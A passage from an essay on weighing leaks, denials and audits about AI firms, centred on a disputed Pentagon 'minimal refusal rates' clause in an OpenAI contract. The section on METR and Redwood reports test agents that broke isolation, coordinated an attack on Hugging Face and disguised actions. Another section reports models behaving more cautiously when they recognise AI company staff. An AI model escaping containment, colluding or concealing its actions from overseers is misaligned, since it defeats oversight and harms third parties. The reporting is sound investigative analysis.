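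Officials routinely plant leaks. A White House official told Pozen that every significant national security announcement came with "a structured layout of how we will do the leaking". In 2012, for example, unnamed officials described the CIA's classified drone strikes in Yemen to reporters, and several of the stories mentioned that the Yemeni government had consented. If the White House authorised those conversations, as Pozen assumed for illustration, it gained public support without having to answer questions about civilian deaths or legal standards. US courts let an agency refuse to confirm or deny that records exist even after such stories appear, because only an official disclosure removes that option.

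Pozen thought that planted leaks also explain why the government so rarely punishes leakers. In the 96 years after the Espionage Act of 1917, it brought roughly a dozen prosecutions over leaks to the media, eight of them under President Obama. If officials punished every real leak, readers would realise that any remaining anonymous disclosures were official, and planting would stop working. Agencies seldom use milder penalties either. When Pozen asked four of them for records of disciplinary action against suspected media leakers, they found none. The usual explanation for the lack of prosecutions, that leakers are hard to catch and to try without revealing more secrets, doesn't explain why milder penalties are also rare.

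In a reply, the political scientist Sagar (2013) doubted that outsiders can judge whether this tolerance does more good than harm, because secrecy hides much of the damage that leaks cause. His objection concerns whether the system is a good one, so it doesn't affect Pozen's warning that an anonymous source may have permission to talk.

A planted story can be accurate, but the people who plant it choose what goes into it, as they do with a press release. If OpenAI or the Pentagon authorised an anonymous account of their contract, that account would add little to their public statements, and an observer should not count it as a separate source. A story is more likely to be a plant if it makes a policy look good, if officials make no effort to find the source, and if the government still won't confirm it on the record. The *Axios* story on the new surveillance wording is hard to classify. It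 helped both parties answer critics by reporting that they had tightened the contract, but it also reported the missing signature, which was less welcome.

### Forged leaks

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign in Latin America that it named "Dark Clark". *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators set up a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center, and used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. Their main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation. Local people did genuine research for the centre, apparently without knowing that Russians ran it, so a reporter who met them could not have taken their sincerity as proof that the centre was trustworthy.

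The campaign had some success. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reported that operators told their superiors that news outlets had picked up their false stories. The operators had a reason to exaggerate, but OpenAI looked into the effects itself and found that false stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did. Publication by a familiar outlet is therefore weak evidence that a document is real unless the outlet explains how it checked.

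AI companies are targets as well. OpenAI reported that a network of probably fake accounts, linked to a China-based operation, had claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. The company called the claim "entirely false". It may well have been, but OpenAI was judging a claim about itself. A company could say the same about a genuine leak, so a claim of forgery needs evidence just as the leak does.

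### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

The most revealing document so far about OpenAI's work for the Pentagon came from the Pentagon itself, which released it to The Intercept in a FOIA lawsuit. A summary attached to TechRadar's story, *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (Udinmwen, 2026), called the files "leaked Pentagon papers". With a leak, readers would need to ask whether the document was genuine and what the leaker wanted. Those are the wrong doubts here, because the government supplied the document and neither party has called it a forgery. It is unclear whether the document is the signed version, as a government lawyer first confirmed, or an earlier draft, as OpenAI and the Pentagon both say.

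The document is an update to OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement, labelled "P00003". It lists the "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" among the things OpenAI must deliver. It defines mission models as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". A refusal rate is the share of requests a model declines.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". It could also mean something narrower. The public version of ChatGPT refuses to help rank targets for drone strikes, and a military customer might want a model that answers such questions but still refuses to spy on Americans. The clause sets no figure and doesn't specify which requests it covers, so even a signed copy wouldn't prove that OpenAI had given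 up its red lines.

The Pentagon almost certainly asked for the clause, because OpenAI itself says it did. The request also fits Hegseth's January memo against usage limits. In a speech that month, he promised not to "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars" (quoted in Inside Government Contracts, 2026).

It is less clear whether OpenAI agreed. The clause may be in force now. It may have been in a version signed on 6 February and dropped from the one signed on 27 February. Or OpenAI may never have signed it.

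Several facts suggest that OpenAI signed P00003. The Intercept had asked the Pentagon only for final, executed contracts and told it to leave out drafts, and nothing The Intercept received was marked as a draft. It also received a separate page, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February, which indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of P00003. This page is good evidence that a signed P00003 exists, but it doesn't prove that the released text is the signed version, because the page is separate and a draft could carry the same label.

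The Intercept also found the request in two documents, which makes misfiling a little less plausible, unless both came from the same folder of drafts.

When The Intercept asked about the clause, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed and executed version. This corroboration is weaker than it sounds, because the lawyer had probably relied on the Pentagon's files rather than memory of the negotiations. If a Pentagon employee had put a draft in the wrong folder, that one error would explain both the release and the confirmation.

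Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. The timing suggests that OpenAI complained to the Pentagon, although nobody has said so. But OpenAI would be just as likely to complain if it had been wrongly accused of signing the clause as if it wanted to hide it, so the timing is barely evidence of whether it signed.

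The lawyer's next message, sent days later, carries more weight. In it, the lawyer wrote that the document "was not the final version" and promised to send the "correct document", without giving a date. A lawyer who knowingly misstates a fact during a lawsuit risks professional discipline, and the judge can ask to see the contract, so the message is fairly good evidence that the released text was a draft.

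The Pentagon's correction is weaker evidence than Microsoft's correction about testing GPT-4 in India, because Microsoft admitted something embarrassing while the Pentagon removed an embarrassment. The department has also reversed itself in another recent dispute with the same news site. *The Intercept Sues U.S. Military Over Iran Casualty Tally and Blacklist* (Valdez, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for US Central Command threatened to put the reporter Nick Turse "on a list of people to disregard". The command later denied that it had such a list. An unnamed official then told Turse that Hegseth's office had ordered staff not to deal with him and "would deny it if challenged". The Intercept is a party to both lawsuits, and the spokesperson may only have been making an angry threat. Still, the episode is a reason to give the Pentagon's second answer less weight than a correction would normally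 get.

Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to the Pentagon's research chief, suggested that the text might be a draft but said he wasn't sure what it was. He offered to explain in full how the Pentagon came to release it and to look into sharing the correct version, then stopped replying. His uncertainty is weak evidence against the idea that everyone who looked could easily tell what the text was.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'". He said the text appeared to be an earlier draft by the department, and that OpenAI had rejected the wording. He also said the language "does not appear in our executed contract", so his denial probably doesn't rest on the technicality that the clause defines a kind of model and doesn't "require" a low refusal rate. If the version signed on 6 February contained the clause, his statement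 that OpenAI never agreed to it would be false in any ordinary sense, even if the parties removed the clause three weeks later.

The Pentagon's denial is narrower than OpenAI's and supports only part of it. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". That would still be true if the clause had been in force from 6 to 27 February, or if the current contract asked for "very few refusals". Bliss may just have been answering a question about the present.

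OpenAI's conduct in February modestly supports its account. On 9 February, three days after the date on the signature page, it announced that military staff would get ChatGPT through a Pentagon website. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that OpenAI had accepted "all lawful uses" but was supplying the same model it gave the public, with the standard guardrails. Google and xAI had removed some restrictions from their models. OpenAI was therefore keeping ordinary refusals in at least one military product that week. But we can infer little from a general chatbot about what OpenAI had agreed to build as a special "mission model".

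The version dated 27 February has the same heading about mission models, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it. The heading shows that the work on special models survived the negotiations. The redaction is weak evidence about the clause, because officials might withhold a description of military models whether or not it mentioned refusals. They may also have meant to withhold the earlier version.

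By early December 2026, the promised correct document did not appear to be public. The public spending record compiled by HigherGov can't replace it because it doesn't reproduce any terms. Outsiders still don't know what the parties signed on 6 February, what the later section now requires, or how often the models OpenAI delivered refuse requests. The evidence favours OpenAI's account that it rejected the clause, but its spokesperson sounded more certain than the evidence warrants.

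### What insiders can know and say

Someone who had read both February versions could easily settle the dispute, but few people have probably done so. Even employees with a security clearance normally see classified material only if their work requires it. Before weighing an insider's view of a contract, an observer should find out whether the insider read it, worked on it or heard about it from colleagues.

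In March 2026 a robotics manager at OpenAI resigned over the Pentagon deal, according to an Agence France-Presse report carried by Space War (2026). Her giving up a senior job is good evidence that she sincerely objected, but weak evidence that the deal had hidden terms, because the terms OpenAI had already published were enough to make many people object.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (Center for AI Safety newsletter, *AISN #81*). Coxon's job let him see how Anthropic behaved, so his criticism of Anthropic deserves more weight than his criticism of OpenAI. His extinction warning is a forecast and rests less on private knowledge. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and did not resign, personally put the risk of extinction within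 a decade at more than 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk. He had no resignation to justify, so his estimate is useful support for the view that the danger is serious. It doesn't support Coxon's charge that Anthropic is irresponsible, and Hubinger's decision to stay suggests he may disagree with it.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (October 2026). Few employees would have been better placed to compare the company's test results with what it published about them, so his opinion matters a good deal to anyone who relies on those reports. But a broken culture could mean rushed deadlines, ignored warnings or false statements to the public, and these would justify very different conclusions. A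 reporter could narrow it down by asking Robinson whether he believed any of OpenAI's published safety reports had left out an important result. His role also wouldn't necessarily have given him access to the Pentagon contract.

Insiders are often vague because they are legally required to keep secrets. People given access to classified information must sign a nondisclosure agreement that binds them for life unless the government releases them. Some must also submit their writing for review before publishing it. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book in 1977 without submitting it. The government didn't contend in court that the book revealed anything classified, but in 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take all his earnings from the book.

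Company agreements are weaker, but they usually protect trade secrets and internal documents even after an employee leaves. Since 2024 OpenAI has released former staff from promises not to criticise it, and Anthropic has said it won't enforce such promises against people who raise safety concerns. Former employees can therefore share their opinions more freely than the evidence behind them. An insider who makes a serious accusation without details may have evidence they aren't free to share.

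Some insiders can still take their concerns to official investigators. A California law in force since January 2026 protects employees who manage the most serious safety risks at large AI developers if they report a catastrophic danger to state or federal authorities. It doesn't give them the same protection for talking to a newspaper. An insider can say publicly that they have made such a report without revealing a secret. That is useful to know, because knowingly misleading an investigator can be a crime.

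It also matters how many people could have spoken out. In a company with thousands of employees, a few will resign in protest over almost any military contract, good or bad. If only ten people had read the contract and three of them resigned over it, that would be much stronger evidence that something in it was wrong. The silence of employees who stay is harder to interpret, because they risk losing their jobs, and in some cases being prosecuted, if they speak out.

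### Comparing denials

After a leak about a company or an accusation by a former employee, the reply is more informative if a known document could prove the reply false. The table compares some replies from companies and the Pentagon.

| Reply | What it covers | What would prove it false |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI "has never agreed" to the refusal clause | Every signed version | Any signed version with the clause |
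| The phrase is in no "active" contract (the Pentagon) | Exact wording, present contracts only | A current contract with that phrase |
| The scanning "does not exist on our systems" (Yahoo, 2016) | The present only | Proof that the scanning was still running |
| OpenAI is strengthening controls and slows down when needed (reply to Robinson) | General conduct | Very little, because "when needed" is OpenAI's judgment |
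| The released text might be a draft (Tiedeman) | Nothing definite | Nothing |
| AT&T would neither confirm nor deny (2006) | Nothing | Nothing |

OpenAI's reply that it is strengthening its controls may be true, but it is almost no evidence against Robinson's charge of a broken culture. A company with a broken culture could be strengthening its controls, perhaps for that reason.

A denial can be dishonest even when a document could disprove it. Crypto AG denied rigging its cipher machines, and the proof stayed hidden for decades. It also matters who holds the document and how likely it is to come out while the speaker still has something to lose. Both points favor OpenAI's denial. The government has the signed contract, so it could expose Evans at any time if he was lying. It has already released related files by mistake or under legal pressure, and a lawyer has promised The Intercept the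 correct version.

Reporters may learn more by showing a company an exact sentence and asking whether it ever signed it than by asking what its contract contains. In March, when The Intercept asked OpenAI for specific contract language, spokesperson Kate Waters sent only links to earlier statements by Sam Altman. In September, faced with an actual clause, the company answered directly about its contract.

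## What an outside checker's word is worth

A company or agency that keeps a document secret can still let an outsider read it and report whether a claim about it is true. The outsider's report can be much better evidence than the organization's own word, or it can add almost nothing. The Swiss police inquiry into Crypto AG, for example, gave the company's customers almost no reason to feel reassured.

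### How much a pass should change a belief

Suppose an observer thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, and a checker then confirms it. How much the observer's estimate should rise depends on how often the checker confirms false claims. Out of 100 true claims and 100 false ones, a fairly careful checker might confirm 95 of the true ones and 30 of the false ones. Of those 125 confirmed claims, 95 are true, so the estimate should rise to 76%. If a less careful checker confirms the same 95 true claims but 70 false ones, 95 of 165 confirmed claims are true, and the estimate should rise only to 58%.

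The table uses the same 50% starting point and assumes that the checker passes 95% of true claims.

| False claims the checker passes | Belief after a pass | Belief after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 5% |
| 30% | 76% | 7% |
| 70% | 58% | 14% |
| 95% | 50% | 50% |

When a checker fails a claim, that is strong evidence the claim is false, even if the checker is lax enough to pass 70% of false claims, because such a checker rarely fails true ones. Criticism from an auditor known for pleasing clients therefore deserves more attention than praise from that auditor.

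These figures assume that the public hears the result either way. Suppose instead that a company can hire three of the careful checkers, who make their mistakes independently, and publish only a favourable report. If its claim is false, it has a 66% chance of getting at least one pass, and if the claim is true, it is almost certain to get one. A published pass then raises belief only to 60%. A company that names its checker before the work starts can't hide an unfavourable report so easily, because people will notice if no report appears.

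A checker can also vouch only for what they examined. A ban on mass surveillance in OpenAI's contract would be reassuring only if four other conditions held too. If each of the five conditions, including the ban, has an independent 80% chance of holding, a checker who proved that the signed contract contains the ban would raise the chance that all five hold from 33% to only 41%.

### What to ask about a checker

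Outsiders can rarely look up how often a checker passes false claims. They can estimate it roughly by asking what the checker saw and may publish, who chose and paid the checker, whether the checker could have given a failing verdict, and whether the system checked is the one people use.

A lawyer who has read the executed contract and every amendment can confirm that it contains a ban, but can confirm little more than a newspaper reader could if the company showed them only excerpts it picked.

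A checker who needs paying customers has a reason to please them. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one, probably because dubious sites had more need to reassure visitors. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission charged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly rechecks it had promised.

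A checker who isn't allowed to publish can't correct a company that exaggerates the result. Nobody can fail a check that has no standard, which is one reason to discount the claim that a model "passed" review under the government's unpublished framework.

Finally, the checker may have tested something other than the product. In April 2025 Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking, where it came second. The version that Meta had released to developers later ranked far lower. A model may also treat a checker differently from a customer. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. The effects were small on average, but they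 are harder to spot in the newest models, whose visible reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the person.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects checkers comes from pollution audits of factories. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment they ran with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor to visit three times a year and measure their emissions.

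The rules were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors caught filing inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, less than the researchers estimated a proper one would cost at most plants, so some auditors were presumably reporting measurements they hadn't taken.

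The experiment included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, and the researchers randomly picked half the plants in each region for a new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central pool. Independent technical agencies repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings had been. The other plants kept the old system, and late in the experiment the agencies repeated readings at a sample of those plants too.

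Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely put a plant's emissions within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants that hadn't hired them, so the difference came from the arrangement, not from choosing more honest auditors. Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest ones, which faced the harshest penalties.

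The 29% is a share of all results, including those from plants within the limit, so auditors must have passed more than 29% of the violations. If half of the true readings were over the limit, auditors passed about 58% of violations under the old system and 12% under the new one. If they also passed 95% of compliant readings, a clean report would raise a 50% belief that a plant was within the limit to 62% under the old system and 89% under the new one.

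The researchers introduced all the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed, although they found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. Some of the changes would be hard to copy for AI. A second team can measure a chimney's emissions again within a couple of weeks, but few people could repeat a test of an unreleased model, and judging whether safeguards are adequate takes more discretion than reading an instrument. Random assignment and central payment would be easier to copy, if enough qualified checkers existed.

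### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their unflattering findings. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed more interested in learning how the test was scored than in stealing its answers. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions, always on a small scale.

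The investigators' access was good by the standards of the field. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers, and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They had started with about 285 transcripts, and OpenAI supplied the rest after they pointed out the limits of that set. To test whether the files were complete, they took 100 random messages between agents and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their files covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. This check is worth more than OpenAI's assurance that it had not redacted the transcripts.

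The investigation also had serious limits. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either. METR now wants outside investigators to be able to run the models and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The transcripts were too long to read in the time available, so the investigators relied heavily on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse them. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but couldn't rule them out.

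METR took no fee, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the investigation. Its need for future access probably put more pressure on it. In a footnote, the investigators wrote that they had worried about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this had affected some of their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. The admission is easy to believe because it hurts METR's reputation for independence. Other checkers who depend on invitations probably feel the same pressure without mentioning it.

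OpenAI set the dates that the investigation could cover and could remove any non-public information except the general terms of the arrangement. METR therefore stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes were any good. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's own report on the incident before it came out. Their work is therefore good evidence about what the agents did in early July, but it is no evidence that OpenAI has solved the problem. As Protect Democracy pointed out in its lawsuit, the public had both reports within about six weeks of the incident.

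### Government testers

The UK's AI Security Institute gets its money from the British government, not AI companies, but it needs the companies' cooperation because it began without any legal power to demand an unreleased model. In its early account of its methods, the institute said that it would not designate any system as safe and that developers remained responsible for their releases. So when a company says the institute tested its model, readers shouldn't assume that the model had to meet a standard.

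Some of the institute's reports are more useful to outsiders than others. In May 2024 it found five models highly vulnerable to basic attempts to get around their safeguards, but it identified them only by colours, so nobody could use the results to judge a particular company. That November it published a joint report with its American counterpart on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which the American testers got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. Both governments were evidently willing at the time to publish an unwelcome result about a named company. The British institute has since published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by AI agents during cyber testing, which METR cites.

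The American centre, CAISI, may no longer have that freedom. In June 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House had told it to stop publishing its evaluations. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the story, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the order. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* says the halt was to last until the government had put the president's new executive order into practice, which could mean a pause or a permanent change. The same page says CAISI has published more than 40 evaluations, but NIST, its parent agency, gave that figure for completed evaluations, so the public may never have seen most of them.

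In a letter about the reported order, the Office of Senator Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible and praised its public work on the weaknesses of Chinese models. Both evaluations the letter cites are of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. An American agency can criticise a Chinese company without upsetting anyone it relies on for access, so those reports are weaker evidence of CAISI's independence than the report on Claude.

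Some of CAISI's work is still public. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), which uses the centre's new name, describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the centre. Scale tried the questions on about 30 models and found that the models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. This is informative about models in general, but it doesn't settle whether the centre may again publish its own evaluations of named models.

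If the order still stands, a company can say that CAISI tested its model and describe the result in its own words, and the testers may be unable to correct that description. Outsiders should then treat it as the company's own claim. Developers also often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards, so a test of such a version can show what the model is capable of, but not how well the released product's safeguards work.

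### Company staff and hired auditors

OpenAI's security-cleared employees may be able to see things that no outside auditor can, such as how the Pentagon uses its models. But they are the least independent checkers, because OpenAI pays them, and secrecy agreements stop them from publishing what they see. The released text doesn't assign OpenAI's embedded engineers to watch for misuse, so a lack of complaints from them wouldn't show that anyone had looked for it. The engineers might still prevent some misuse. If OpenAI announced that its cleared staff had seen no violations, observers should treat the announcement as OpenAI's own word, though based on better access than its press office has.

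The White House accord of 29 September 2026 promises more independence. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. Their deadline for putting minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place is a month after that. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026) reports that the controls under review are the companies' own. A company with modest standards could therefore pass more easily than one with demanding standards.

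The accord also doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, which Desai (2026) criticised in *Schellman CEO*. Avani Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would probably gain from rules favouring accredited firms, but anyone can check the complaint against the public accord. Another auditor similarly argued in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The prices in Gujarat suggest that such undercutting is a real danger.

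Anthropic has proposed a more ambitious arrangement. In a September essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to embed outside evaluators in the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not findings merely because they were unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff find it hard to criticise them. But he also said that auditors need access to people more than to documents, which embedding would give them. Rotating the evaluators might preserve that access while keeping them from growing too close to the staff.

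Anthropic's reported choice of evaluator is also a concern. The blog post *Accenture as an AI referee?* (claudenews, 2026) relayed an Engadget story that Anthropic had picked the consulting firm Accenture, though the scope, access and reporting procedure were still undefined. Accenture already had a partnership with Anthropic to help large businesses adopt its models, so it might hesitate to publish a finding that would frighten customers away.

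In January 2026 Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, and colleagues proposed a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" that would make such audits easier to compare. The scale runs from short audits of particular systems with limited access to continuous checking designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. The six-day audit at OpenAI, which covered seven agreed questions, would probably rank near the bottom. The scale would show readers how thorough an audit was meant to be, but not how often the auditor passes false claims, which only repeat checks like those in Gujarat can measure.

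The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, which comes closer to Gujarat's central pool. Government institutes also test models, so the paper overstates the problem when it says that AI safety claims rely "entirely" on companies' own tests or on vendors they select. But its concern about vendors does apply to the accord, whose auditors will be vendors that the companies select.

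### Overseers who work in secret

The accord asks auditors to examine safety controls, not the terms of classified contracts. For the contract terms, the public depends mostly on officials who can read secret files. These include the intelligence committees in Congress, the inspectors general who investigate their own departments, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves wiretaps of suspected spies and terrorists.

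From 1979 to 2012, the court rejected only 11 of nearly 34,000 applications. That figure alone doesn't show how many bad applications it approved, because officials often change or withdraw an application that a judge dislikes. During three months in 2013, about 24% of applications changed substantively before the court decided.

One overseer can miss errors that another finds. In 2016 and 2017 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved four successive FBI requests to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported 17 significant errors and omissions in those requests, including the FBI's failure to tell the court that Page had been an approved contact of the CIA for several years. The judges, who normally hear only from the government, had relied on what the FBI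 gave them, while Horowitz's team reviewed more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 people. The judges were better protected from political pressure than Horowitz was, but he had much better access to the facts.

Members of the intelligence committees can also rely too much on what an agency tells them. In June 2013 the chairs of both committees, Dianne Feinstein and Mike Rogers, said publicly that the NSA's phone records had helped to stop Najibullah Zazi's subway plot. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board later reviewed that claim and rejected it. The chairs had access to secrets, but on this point they added little to the NSA's own account. Senator Wyden, by contrast, knew that James Clapper had given a false answer but couldn't publicly correct it.

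The Pentagon's inspector general would be well placed to compare OpenAI's signed contract with records of how the military uses its models. But the president can dismiss inspectors general, and Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. The defense secretary can also block some of the office's investigations on national security grounds, though Congress must then receive an explanation. An inspector general who criticised the contract would risk losing their job, so the criticism would be strong evidence. A clean report would be weaker evidence, but still better than a statement from the Pentagon's press office if the inspector general had read the signed contract and the usage records.

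## Putting the evidence together with numbers

Most outsiders will never see an inspector general's report on OpenAI's contract, so they have to combine the available evidence themselves. The dispute over "minimal refusal rates" is a good example because some evidence supports each side and one document could settle it. The exact claim is that the version of P00003 that OpenAI and the Pentagon signed on 6 February 2026 does not contain that phrase. The figures below are illustrative judgments, not measurements.

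### Choosing a starting point

A reference class is a group of past cases similar enough to the present one to help predict its outcome. Most claims belong to several classes, and the estimate can depend on which one is used. Of the nine famous government claims in the earlier table, three (33%) held up well. If evidence became public twice as often for false claims as for true ones, the share that held up among all such claims, including those whose evidence stayed secret, would be 50%. If it became public five times as often, the share would be 71%.

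That class is a poor fit because someone publicly vouched for each claim in it. Its success rate already includes the effect of official assurances, so an observer who started from that rate and then gave OpenAI's denial full weight would count the same kind of evidence twice.

A better starting point is the period before any denials, when the Pentagon was asking AI companies for looser limits. Google and xAI removed some restrictions from their models, and Anthropic refused to drop its last two. OpenAI accepted "all lawful uses" but kept its ordinary guardrails in the chatbot it gave military staff. One or two of the four companies therefore resisted (25% or 50%), depending on whether OpenAI counts.

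This count also needs correcting for selection bias. Accepted terms end up in signed contracts, which FOIA requests can reach, while the law lets agencies withhold many drafts. If accepted demands are twice as likely to become public as rejected ones, the 25% becomes 40% and the 50% becomes 67%. But a very public refusal like Anthropic's gets more attention than a signed contract or a draft, which pushes the correction the other way. Even odds are a reasonable prior, with a range of 30% to 70% because four cases can't support a narrower one.

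### Multiplying the ratios

In each likelihood ratio below, the first number is for a signed version without the clause, so 1:3 means the evidence is three times as likely if the signed version has the clause.

| Evidence | Ratio (lacks : contains) | Odds so far | Probability that the clause is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | – | 1:1 | 50% |
| Pentagon released the text when asked for signed versions | 1:3 | 1:3 | 25% |
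| Its lawyer confirmed the text | 1:1.2 | 1:3.6 | 22% |
| OpenAI flatly denied agreeing to it | 4:1 | 1.1:1 | 53% |
| The Pentagon denied it too | 1.5:1 | 1.7:1 | 63% |

The figure for the release could reasonably be stronger. FOIA officers presumably send the wrong version much less than a third of the time, and a ratio of 1:10 would lower the final answer to 33%. The milder figure allows for another kind of selection. The lawsuit produced more than 400 pages, and reporters wrote about the most startling clause they found. If a few rejected drafts had slipped into the files, they would be likely to contain startling wording.

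OpenAI's denial gets the largest ratio because a later document release could prove it false. According to The Intercept, spokesperson Nate Evans also said that the Pentagon proposed the clause, OpenAI rejected it and the Pentagon agreed to remove it. A company that had signed the clause could have declined to comment or chosen narrower words. If 80% of companies without such a clause would deny it this flatly, and 20% of companies with one would, the ratio is 4:1.

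The Pentagon's denial and its lawyer's later message that the text "was not the final version" together get only 1.5:1, because the spokesperson mentioned only "active" contracts and the department changed its account after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. A reader might give the lawyer's message a separate 2:1, because misleading an opponent in a lawsuit is risky, and would then reach 77%.

The same evidence leads to 42% if the prior is 30% instead of 50%, and to 80% if the prior is 70%. The clause is probably absent, but it would not be surprising if it turned up.

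### Evidence that shares a source

The lawyer's confirmation, considered alone, would look almost as damaging to OpenAI as the release. Someone who mistakenly treated it as independent might give it 1:3 as well, and the final probability would fall from 63% to 40%, changing the conclusion from "probably absent" to "probably present".

The confirmation deserves much less weight because the lawyer probably relied on the same Pentagon file that produced the release. Suppose the lawyer would have confirmed the signed version 95% of the time and a misfiled draft 80% of the time. The confirmation then favors the signed version by a ratio of only about 1.2 to 1. If the lawyer had first called the people who negotiated the contract, a ratio near 3 to 1 would have been fair.

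The second item's ratio therefore has to take the first item as given:

ratio for both = ratio for the first × ratio for the second, given the first

If that is too hard to judge, one can follow *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning, and treat the related items as one event. One then estimates how likely the Pentagon was to both release this text and confirm it.

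Wittgenstein imagined a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) adds a case in which the man buys two different papers that both used the same wire report. The second paper provides some evidence, since its editors might have caught an error, but less than an independent report would. Much coverage of secret agreements similarly relies on a shared source. Twenty outlets may repeat The Intercept's story about the clause, all based on the same pages.

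There is a formula for one simple case. If sources make normally distributed errors of the same typical size, and any two of them have correlation ρ, then k sources are worth this many independent ones, as *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) notes:

k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Ten sources with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent ones, and even a thousand would count as less than two. In the table, the release and the confirmation together count as about 1.2 independent items, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7. This is only a rough check, because witnesses don't behave like measuring instruments.

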